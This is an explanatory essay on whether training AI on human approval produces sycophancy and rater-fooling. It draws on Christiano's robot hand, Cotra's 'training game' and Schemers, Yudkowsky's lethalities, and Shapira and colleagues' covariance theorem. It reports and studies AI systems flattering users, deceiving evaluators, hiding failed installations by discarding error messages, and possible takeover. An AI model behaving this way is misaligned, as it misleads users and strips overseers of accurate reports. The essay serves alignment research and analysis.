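# Does optimizing human approval necessarily produce sycophancy?

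## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Chatbot developers adopted it because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, are easy for a person to recognise but very hard to write as a formula. But the method rewards approval, meaning an evaluator's judgement of an output at the time of rating, and people sometimes approve of answers that are wrong, flattering or only superficially good. Several writers on AI safety have argued that a model trained on approval will learn to please and fool its evaluators, and will do so more as its abilities outgrow theirs. Their opponents regard errors of judgement in training data as an ordinary engineering fault that developers can find and fix.

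### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual procedure starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text and, usually, to imitate written examples of good answers. The model's distribution of outputs before any preference training is called the base policy. Developers give the model a prompt, draw two or more answers from it, and ask an evaluator which is better. The evaluator may be a paid annotator, a user of the product, or another model standing in for them. Annotator feedback and user feedback can differ a good deal, because a user has a stake in hearing that their own business plan is brilliant and an annotator doesn't.

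People cannot judge millions of outputs, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number, *r*(*x*, *y*), and the standard assumption ties differences in that number to probabilities of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The fit uses only these choices, which don't show whether the evaluator picked an answer because it was right or because it sounded right. The reward model therefore learns to reward both qualities, in proportion to how much each influenced the evaluators.

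Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. If β is the weight of that penalty and π₀ the base policy, the best attainable policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

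The formula multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Optimization pressure is how hard training or selection pushes outputs toward higher reward, and a small β means strong pressure. Sampling a hundred answers and keeping the one with the highest score also applies optimization pressure, without changing the model.

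An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the exponential. Suppose the base policy goes along with a user's mistake in 10% of its answers and corrects it in the other 90%, and the reward model scores going along one point higher. That gap reflects a fairly mild human preference, with evaluators choosing the agreeable answer about 73 times in 100. The optimal policy goes along 45% of the time with β = 0.5, and 94% of the time under the stronger optimization pressure of β = 0.2. If the reward model instead scored the correction one point higher, those figures would fall to 1.5% and below 0.1%. Optimization pressure amplifies whatever preference the evaluators have, so the outcome depends heavily on which answer they prefer.

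### Sycophancy and rater-fooling

Sycophancy is endorsing or flattering a user's stated or implied view when accuracy or sound judgement requires otherwise. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophancy. For example, suppose a user mentions that she has started antibiotics for her cold and asks how soon they will clear it up. A sycophantic model answers "within two or three days" without telling her that antibiotics do nothing against cold viruses.

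Rater-fooling is producing wrong or poor work that evaluators take to be good, whether or not it agrees with their views. The standard example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short video clips and used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, much as developers later did with text. OpenAI's account of the work describes a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators saw only a flat video and had trouble judging depth. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

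The hand won approval for work it had not done, although it had no user to flatter or agree with. Conversely, a chatbot may flatter its user even when an annotator recognises the flattery and marks it down. Rater-fooling and sycophancy therefore overlap but are different faults, and the general argument about approval is strictly about rater-fooling. It predicts sycophancy only if evaluators' errors favour agreement and praise. That is plausible, especially where users do the rating, but it is a claim about people that has to be measured.

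### How the argument took shape

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, extended the worry from a simulated hand to a whole society. He described a slow failure, in which machine learning makes people better and better at getting what they can measure while things they cannot measure fall behind, and a separate danger from systems that seek influence. Only the slow failure is about approval. In the discussion under the essay, he thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone by having them do whatever should lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. Once things had gone wrong, the videos would still look fine, and recognising the trouble would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, quoted an earlier text in which Christiano was "quite confident" that a world which looks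 appealing on screen differs from a good one, and that the gap, already large, would grow much larger.

That is a strong claim about a tendency, but Christiano's forecast was mild. He told Shulman his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, and immediately added that he had made the number up.

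Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, brought the word "sycophant" into the argument in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, relying only on tests the child designs. Some candidates are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are Schemers, who have their own plans and behave well until they have the job. Any of them can pass the child's tests. The child represents people training a model more capable than themselves, and the hiring represents the training process, which also selects based on outward performance.

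Cotra's Sycophant models "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". In one of her thought experiments, a model that gives financial advice puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. In another, a biotechnology model covertly releases pathogens so that it can quickly provide the cure. By the definitions above, most of her examples are cases of rater-fooling, since they don't flatter anyone's opinion. Her use of the word also implies a motive, which ordinary talk of sycophantic chatbots does not. She expected that people would sometimes notice such behaviour afterwards and penalise it, but thought it very unclear whether the penalty would turn the model into a Saint or teach it to hide the behaviour. She described her own view of how hard the whole problem would be as fairly unstable.

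A year later Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) replaced the image with a step-by-step argument. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model named Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, with rewards that come largely from human judgement. By the end of training Alex can plan well and understands its own situation, including the psychology of the people who score it. Because those people make systematic errors, deceit will earn more reward than honesty in many episodes. Alex will be able to recognise these episodes, and training will push it to exploit them because training reinforces whatever earns reward. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game", which means making one's behaviour look as desirable as possible while knowingly disregarding what the evaluators intended whenever that conflicts with getting reward. She suggested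 that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have done better by concealing or softening what it knew about the motion of the Earth. Most of the behaviour she had in mind is less dramatic, such as seeming more hardworking, more thoughtful or more politically congenial than one is.

The most exacting step in Cotra's argument is her comparison of plain honesty with the training game. She argued that honesty can at best tie, and only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could see that dishonesty would earn more reward. A few such situations are enough to make the training game the better strategy. She therefore expected better raters to change the game without ending it, because if Magma hired more thoughtful evaluators, training would reward whatever manipulated them.

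Her essay's conclusion that an AI takeover is more likely than not depends on three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training scales far enough to produce them, and that safety work stays basic. She adopted the assumptions about racing and safety work as starting points, without asserting that they were true. She accepted that manipulation of evaluators during training would do limited harm, similar to that done when students manipulate teachers or consultants manipulate clients, and that ordinary fixes would remove the great majority of safety problems unrelated to takeover. In the essay's appendices, she wrote that she did not think a takeover was inevitable, though she expected that avoiding one would take a deliberate move away from plain human feedback. In March 2023, she said in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that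 her estimate of the chance of extinction from AI had fallen from its peak, partly because the public had reacted more cautiously than she expected and partly because she now saw more things that alignment researchers could usefully try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the shortest and harshest version of the argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) site. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns accurately from their feedback therefore learns an inaccurate account of what they want, because predicting their scores well requires predicting their mistakes. He concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximising human ratings would kill the raters. He gives the reason in an earlier item, which is that a system can get a high score by deceiving,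 corrupting or replacing whoever assigns the scores.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would fail to solve the problem in the time available, on a first attempt that they cannot repeat if it goes wrong. He said he was not claiming that the problem is impossible in principle, and wrote that ordinary science would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Four premises

The authors differ in tone and in how much they try to prove, but the argument they share comes down to four premises.

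- **The error premise:** evaluators make systematic errors that favour some bad outputs.
- **The exploitation premise:** training on approval finds and uses those errors.
- **The widening premise:** the errors available for use grow as models become more capable than their evaluators.
- **The no-repair premise:** no improvement in raters, feedback or data keeps pace with that growth indefinitely.

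The error premise depends on the errors being systematic. If annotators press the wrong button one time in ten at random, the mistakes average out over many comparisons and the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. But if the mistakes always go in the same direction, no amount of data will remove them. The robot hand benefited from a systematic error, since every evaluator misjudged depth in the same clips for the same reason.

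The error premise and the exploitation premise together imply that a model trained on approval will produce some bad outputs because evaluators like them. They do not establish how many or how bad, and the effect might be only a slight excess of confident phrasing. Under the widening premise, the problem grows as models become stronger. A stronger model searches more of the possible answers, so it finds more that look better than they are. It also takes on work that its evaluators cannot follow. Yudkowsky has both in mind when he writes that people can neither check all the options a smarter system considers nor foresee the consequences of the one it picks.

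The trend is not automatic, though, because a stronger model can also do more of the work properly. A hand that has learned to grasp balls has little to gain from hovering in front of them. As models improve, they may have more errors to exploit but get a smaller share of their reward from exploiting them. Whether more capable models are more sycophantic, or better at fooling raters, has to be measured.

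Without the no-repair premise, the argument shows only that developers face recurring maintenance. Evaluators err, models exploit the errors, developers fix them, and the next model brings new ones. The argument concludes that the fault grows with capability for as long as approval remains the training signal, and this follows only if repair must at some point fall behind. That is a very strong premise, because "indefinitely" covers every future method of evaluation as well as the present ones. It is also the premise that an experiment can do least to settle.

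### Pleasing, and wanting to please

Discussions of the argument tend to conflate three conclusions. The weakest, about incentives, is that approval training gives higher reward to some outputs that please or deceive. A stronger one, about behaviour, is that models trained this way produce those outputs, and produce more of them than before. The strongest, about motives, is that approval becomes a goal of the models, which they will pursue in new ways when circumstances change.

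The robot hand example shows the difference between an incentive, the behaviour it produces and a desire for approval. Evaluators preferred the clips in which the hand blocked the view, which created the incentive, and training strengthened the movement that earned reward. This fully explains the behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that the simulated hand's controller wanted to be well thought of or had any notion that someone was watching.

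Evidence for one conclusion is therefore weak evidence for the next. Establishing the incentive requires only looking at what evaluators and reward models prefer, without training anything. Establishing a change in behaviour requires comparing models before and after training. Establishing a motive requires either seeing what a model does in situations unlike those it trained on, where habit and desire lead to different actions, or finding a way to identify the motive from the model's internal workings.

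The main statements of the argument differ on what the model wants. The Sycophants in Cotra's 2021 essay want approval by definition. In 2022 she left the question open, claiming that training favours the strategy of playing the training game and that a model might play it even if it has quite different aims. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing in item 16 of his list that training hard on an exact objective does not put that objective inside the system. His example is that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they use contraception. By the same reasoning, a model trained to earn approval may end up wanting something else. A sceptic can use this point to support a milder conclusion, since hardly anyone wants an electrode in their brain, even though people know that one in the right place would deliver more reward than anything else in life.

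### Two senses of "necessarily"

The claim that optimizing approval *necessarily* produces these faults can mean that they appear at the optimum under any imperfect evaluator, or that they appear in real training. Much of the disagreement comes from one side defending the claim in one sense while the other side attacks it in the other sense.

The claim is close to a truism when approval is perfectly maximised. If the best output is not the one with the highest approval, a system that perfectly maximises approval will not produce it. Yudkowsky's phrase "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" describes this case. However, an evaluator's errors matter here only if they change which answer ranks first. An evaluator who confuses the third-best answer with the fourth, but always recognises the best, does no damage. Errors very likely do affect the top rank when the space of possible answers is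 enormous and contains answers designed to impress. This is even more likely when evaluators cannot check the answer, because their labels alone then cannot separate what is true from what merely appears true.

Real training stops well short of the optimum. It starts from a base policy that may hardly ever produce the deceptive answer, penalizes departures from that policy, runs for a finite time, and uses a reward model that is only an estimate. A tendency that is certain in the limit can therefore still be negligible by the time developers stop. It can also be severe, as the invented figures above suggest. The outcome depends on how strongly the evaluators lean, how often the base policy errs in that direction, and how much pressure developers apply.

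Cotra does not find the shortfall very reassuring. She wrote that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, may fall short of the optimum in many strange ways, but probably not in the ways that would be most convenient. Anyone who expects a capable model to stay honest when dishonesty would earn more reward is claiming to know how training will fail to find the higher-reward strategy. In the appendices, she described the kind of evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would have to show that a model has some ability, set up training that rewards using it, and correctly predict that the model will do some other specific thing instead, and they would have to do this many times in different domains.

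Cotra reported the opponents' reply in 2021: training settles on whichever good strategy it reaches most easily, not necessarily the highest-scoring one, and "answer all questions honestly" could be the easiest to reach. Researchers have found that image classifiers trained on red objects of a certain shape tend to rely on colour and ignore shape, because colour is easier to learn. If honesty is similarly easy to learn, a model rewarded for honest answers to questions that people can check might also answer honestly when people are confused or mistaken. Nobody could settle by reflection alone which strategy is easiest. Cotra wrote that she could learn little from experiments on existing models, then of GPT-3's generation, because they lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game.

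### The case for repair

The opposing view accepts the error premise and most of the exploitation premise, and builds on them. Yudkowsky describes the errors as regular, describable and predictable, which suggests that a developer could describe, predict and correct for them. If evaluators favour agreement, a developer can measure by how much, add comparisons in which the agreeing answer is the worse one, or subtract the measured bias from the reward. To rule this out, the pessimist needs errors that are regular enough for a model to learn but so obscure that no developer ever notices them. Such errors may exist, but the premise that evaluators make systematic mistakes does not establish that they do.

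The history of the robot hand can equally be read as an example of a mistake being fixed, since someone noticed that people were being fooled and a few white lines solved the problem. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 was also obvious enough that users complained. Many of the mistakes that evaluators make also become clear later without any special insight, when the program crashes or the investment fails, and developers can use those outcomes in training.

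A remedy also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Cotra's appendices consider a ladder of evaluators in which sixth-graders judge how honestly Alex talks to third-graders, ninth-graders judge how it talks to sixth-graders, and so on, so that Alex learns to expect a judge better informed than the person it is talking to. She objects that Alex could always behave as though the most informed and thoughtful people available were judging it, and deceive only where even they would be fooled. She is right that the ladder therefore can't guarantee honesty, but most developers would be very pleased with a chatbot that behaved this way. If it always spoke as if the best experts in the field were listening, it would lose nearly all the sycophancy people complain about today and keep only the errors those experts share. Cotra also thought other remedies would partly work. Requiring the model to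 justify its answers should work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to produce and decisive, but much less well in policy or economics. Drawing feedback from people with very different outlooks should cancel some of their biases, though some tactics, including flattery, work on almost everyone.

The opposing case challenges the widening premise directly by arguing that evaluators can improve too, since the models that create the difficulty can also help with the checking. Assisted evaluation gives evaluators AI critiques, debates, tools or decomposed tasks so that they can judge work they could not judge alone. Cotra's optimists would reward one approval-seeking model for exposing the tricks of another. Shulman, answering Christiano in 2019, argued that a state of partly successful alignment would not last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI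 would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo manipulation already under way. Christiano thought that most routes to very serious deception pass through intermediate stages that a weaker AI could recognise and that would therefore earn low reward. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but quite late.

All of these replies depend on somebody noticing the bad behaviour. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay whose author thinks well of the alignment of current models but worries about future ones, states that the problem is close to trivial if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. The researchers working with the robot hand found out that it had not grasped the ball. If they had had no way to discover this, the clips would have gone into the training data as successes, and every later measurement based on the same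 evaluators would have seemed to confirm that the hand was grasping well.

This makes the record of successful repairs hard to interpret. Developers repair the errors they discover, so the list of known errors will always look largely repaired, however many undiscovered errors remain. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing tasks whose answers she knows and the evaluators do not, then measuring how often training teaches a model to mislead them and how much of the damage a given remedy undoes. Such experiments can test the error and exploitation premises directly, and can show whether a remedy works at one particular distance between model and evaluator. To learn how the result changes as that distance grows, experimenters have to repeat the experiment with stronger models or weaker evaluators and extrapolate, and here the two sides disagree again.

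## Theory: when evaluators prefer agreement

The earlier example of a chatbot that goes along with a user's mistake used invented numbers, and its outcome depended on whether the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than the correction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves a general version of that point and tests it on public reward models.

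Their analysis concerns prompts that convey a false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks it can. The researchers classify each possible answer as either endorsing the belief or not, and define a model's sycophancy as its average probability of endorsing the belief over such prompts. This definition excludes mistakes on questions where the user has expressed no view, which are ordinary incompetence.

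### From reward to behaviour

The analysis starts from the formula for the best attainable policy, written slightly differently from before:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, the inverse of the penalty weight that β denoted earlier, so a large β now means strong pressure. Z is the average of e^(βr) under the base policy. An answer becomes more likely if its e^(βr) is above Z and less likely if it is below.

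Now let *g* be any feature of an answer that one can put a number on. Its average under the optimized policy is the base policy's average of *g* · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's own average of *g* leaves

change in average *g* = Cov(*g*, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers drawn from the base policy. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have higher rewards, in the exponential sense, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. The equation is exact at every level of pressure. It also has nothing in particular to do with sycophancy. The feature could equally be "contains an error that evaluators miss", so the theorem covers rater-fooling as well, though to apply it somebody has to know which answers contain such errors.

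For sycophancy, *g* is 1 when the answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the base policy's probability of endorsing, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among endorsing answers, and m₀ the same average among the others. The covariance then reduces to a comparison of two groups:

change in endorsement = *p*(1 − *p*)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The sign depends only on which group has the larger exponential average. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is greatest when the base policy endorses half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. Optimization can only reweight answers that the base policy already produces, so if a model almost always corrects the muscle myth, whatever the user thinks, there are very few endorsements to amplify.

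When optimization is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula becomes simpler still:

change in endorsement ≈ β · *p*(1 − *p*) · Δ

The reward gap, Δ, is the average reward of responses that endorse the user's false belief minus the average reward of responses that correct it. Under weak optimization pressure, sycophancy on a prompt rises if Δ is positive and falls if it is negative.

### A worked example

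In the simplest case, every answer to a prompt that endorses a false belief earns one fixed reward and every correction earns another. Optimization then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the endorsement reward minus the correction reward. If the base policy endorses the belief 30% of the time (odds of 3 to 7) and β = 1, a Δ of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises the endorsement rate to 54%. A Δ of −1 lowers it to 14%.

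| Base rate of endorsement | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 30% | −1 | 14% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | +1 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

A low base rate protects the model only at first. With a gap of +1 and β = 1, a model that starts out endorsing the belief 1% of the time ends up at only 2.7%. But the formula puts no limit on β, and once β times the gap reaches 4.6, that model endorses the belief half the time. A model that starts at 30% reaches that point at 0.85. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, so one can't match a real training run to an entry in the table.

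### Rare answers with very high rewards

In practice, rewards vary within each group, so the average gap can be misleading. As β grows, the exponential averages m₁ and m₀ depend increasingly on the few highest-scoring answers in each group. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which endorsing answers always score 1, while most corrections score 0 and a small fraction score much higher.

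For example, if one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average reward of a correction is 0.05 and the reward gap is +0.95. The base policy endorses the belief 30% of the time, as before. Because the gap is positive, weak optimization increases sycophancy, to 39% at β = 0.5. The rate then falls to 32% at β = 1 and 1.4% at β = 2, where the optimized policy produces little besides the corrections that score 5.

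Swapping the two groups gives the case that should worry a developer. If corrections always score 1, and endorsements score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5, sycophancy falls to 22% at β = 0.5, but rises to 28% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 2. The endorsements that score 5 make up only 0.3% of the base policy's responses. A developer who checked the average gap, or who tried the training under light pressure, would have concluded that the training was fixing the problem.

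In the limit of large β, this becomes perfect maximization, where only the top-ranked answers matter. If people preferred just one kind of flattery to every other answer, the optimum would be sycophantic, even if they usually disliked flattery.

Best-of-N selection, in which developers draw N answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest reward, obeys a similar theorem. It changes the average of any feature by N times the feature's covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking of answers enters the formula, so a reward gap of 0.01 between endorsements and corrections can raise the endorsement rate as much as a gap of 10, provided it is consistent. If every endorsement outscores every correction, the selected answer is a correction only when all N draws are corrections. A model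 that endorses 30% of the time then does so in 76% of selected answers with N = 4 and in 97% with N = 10. If every correction outscores every endorsement, the figure for N = 4 is 0.8%.

### How comparisons produce the gap

Optimization amplifies the gap in reward between endorsing a user's belief and correcting it but doesn't create it, so the gap must come from the comparisons used to train the reward model. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which an evaluator chooses between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. A comparison between two endorsements doesn't show whether the evaluator prefers endorsement to correction.

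Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that evaluators choose the endorsing answer. Log-odds are the natural unit because they convert choice probabilities back into differences in score. If human choices fit this relationship and data are unlimited, the learned reward gap equals the statistic. It measures bias toward the user's view, whatever that view is. The statistic can be positive for prompts from users with opposite views, so a dataset that covers both sides of every controversy can still teach a reward model to favor agreement.

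The reward gap can be negative even when most evaluators prefer the endorsing answer. Suppose 90% of endorsing answers are pleasant enough to beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of all comparisons with corrections. In log-odds, however, the first group contributes about +0.36 to the average and the second about −0.46, so the reward gap is slightly negative and weak optimization reduces sycophancy.

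The researchers prove that such a reversal is possible however large the majority, but in practice it seems confined to small majorities. If 95% of endorsing answers each won 95% of the time, the remaining 5% would have to win less than once in a billion billion comparisons to turn the gap negative. No dataset could measure a rate that low, let alone train a reward model to reproduce it. The raw win rate is therefore good evidence about the reward gap when it shows a large preference for agreement, but weak evidence when the preference is slim.

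Human choices may also not fit the formula, which assumes that every answer can be placed on a single scale of merit. The paper constructs four answers whose pairwise win rates fit no such scale. Their mixed-pair bias is +0.32, yet the reward model that fits them best has a gap of −0.07. The gap is certain to have the same sign as the bias if the bias is large compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, a bias above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A bias of 0.22 corresponds to evaluators choosing the endorsing answer about 56% of the time.

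*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons evaluators might prefer agreement. An evaluator may like the answer that feels more supportive or saves the user's face, without sharing the user's belief. Or the evaluator may hold the same mistaken belief and mark the correction as wrong.

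If the bias depends heavily on the rater sharing the belief expressed in the prompt, it should be strongest when the prompt's writer also rates the answers, because that person is certain to hold the belief. The paper therefore conjectures that users who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent annotators do. Its experiments do not test this. A clean test would have each prompt's writer and an independent annotator rate the same pairs of answers.

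Existing datasets give only a hint. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response in three sets of human comparisons validated the user. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one, was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on the answers they get, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a set from annotators in five countries. This is the direction the conjecture predicts for users' votes, but the two datasets also differ in their participants, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers, any of which could account for the contrast. The measure also counts which response won but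 not by how much, so it can't settle the sign of the reward gap. Still, the contrast makes it hard to believe that evaluators have a fixed tendency to favor agreement that carries over to every dataset.

### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap is positive in practice, using factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark. Most of the questions came from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says he is really not sure. In others, the model has already answered, and the user objects and asks whether it is sure.

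Researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing a model to support the user's stance in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses endorsing the user's stance had the higher average reward. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Within that range, larger reward models were no better at favouring corrections, though companies often use much larger ones.

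The figure is best treated as rough, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would show a positive gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Their prompt templates also include one in which the user tentatively suggests the *correct* answer, where the reward model would be right to prefer endorsement. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and proposes blue, which involves no misconception.

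They then divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-N selection to responses from another model, which had been trained on written examples but not with RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This test is weaker than it may appear, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. It does show that a gap measured on responses written under instructions carries over to a different model's responses written without them, which was not guaranteed.

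A version of that second model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original over the full set of prompts. This can happen even if most prompts have a negative gap, because the total also depends on how often the base policy endorses in each group of prompts. Suppose the gap is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest, with β = 1. If the base policy endorses 30% of the time everywhere, average sycophancy falls by about two percentage points. If it endorses 30% of the time on the first group but only 1% on the second, because it knows those answers well, sycophancy rises by about eight points, since there was little to reduce where the reward favoured correction. It is unknown whether this explains the comparison, because two checkpoints can't isolate the effect of the reward gap from everything else that changed between them.

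### A conditional result and its idealizations

Despite the paper's title, the theorem is conditional. Approval training amplifies sycophancy where the reward favours it and reduces it elsewhere. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise interprets the result as a finding about direction, which does not establish that RLHF amplifies sycophancy in all cases. Of the four premises, the theorem assumes the error premise and derives the exploitation premise from it for an idealized kind of training. It does not support the widening premise or the no-repair premise. If anything, the formula suggests that repair is possible, because the same optimization pressure reduces sycophancy when the gap is negative, and the paper that presents the formula also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy.

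The theory relies on strong idealizations. The link from comparisons to reward assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores. The link from reward to behaviour assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. The formula gives full weight to a high-scoring answer however rarely the base policy produces it, but an actual training run can only reinforce answers it samples. The sudden reversals at high pressure, in either direction, are therefore less certain in practice.

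The analysis's most consequential simplification is probably that it treats each prompt separately, so the reward for agreeing with a false belief comes only from comparisons on that prompt. Real models, however, generalize across prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that evaluators may rightly prefer agreement when users are correct, and that a model could learn from those comparisons to associate agreement in general with reward.

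*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an even less direct route to sycophancy. The researchers measured how often OLMo 3, an openly documented language model, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, yet the researchers found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Most of the increase came from pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model from the same family wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and the trained model apparently picked up this difference from answers on unrelated subjects. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers,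 the rate was 0.6%, compared with 35% with the original labels.

The covariance theorem still holds here because it applies to whatever reward the training implies. The account of where that reward comes from fits less well. No evaluator had preferred agreement to correction in those pairs, and an audit for that preference would have had no mixed pairs to examine.

The theorem also doesn't explain why a base policy endorses false beliefs in the first place, and deference to the user may have little to do with it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed the user's claim about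 as often when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the reply. Much of what looks like deference to the user may therefore be a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt, which evaluators have good reason to reward when those claims are true.

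## Theory: when evaluators cannot check the answer

Evaluators who have no preference for agreement or flattery can still reward bad work because they cannot see what happened, as with the robot hand. People who rate AI agents often have the same problem. An agent may run hundreds of commands or read dozens of web pages, while the rater sees only the final message or a log.

### What the evaluator sees

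Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. The agent sees the full state of its environment. The evaluator sees only certain observations, such as a log file, and different courses of events can produce the same log. She therefore forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), the probability she gives to each course of events *s* after seeing the log *o*. If G(*s*) is the total true reward of *s*, the log's value to her is the average

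apparent value of *o* = Σ B(*s* | *o*) · G(*s*)

When the evaluator compares two logs, her probability of choosing each one follows the usual formula, with their apparent values as the scores. She knows exactly what she wants and can be wrong only about what happened. The researchers consider this an optimistic model of a human evaluator and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

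Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything that happened. If each course of events always produces the same log and comparisons are unlimited, the reward model learns apparent value, and the policy that maximizes the learned reward is the one whose logs look best to her on average.

### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation earns another 10, and a failed one loses 5. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can add a short suffix that discards error messages. With the suffix, a success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves no trace. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts an extra point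 in this example.

A log that shows only the drivers therefore has two explanations. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, which is worth −5. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, she values the log at −2. She values a log with a visible failure at −4. So hiding a failure raises her approval by two points but makes the true outcome one point worse.

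If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options after installing the drivers have these average values:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Suspicion is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers. At 50% suspicion, training favours discarding errors. It starts to favour honest logging when suspicion reaches 5/(5 + *r*), which is about 83% here, where *r* is the extra penalty. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on an artificial evaluator's choices, and the agents changed their behaviour exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

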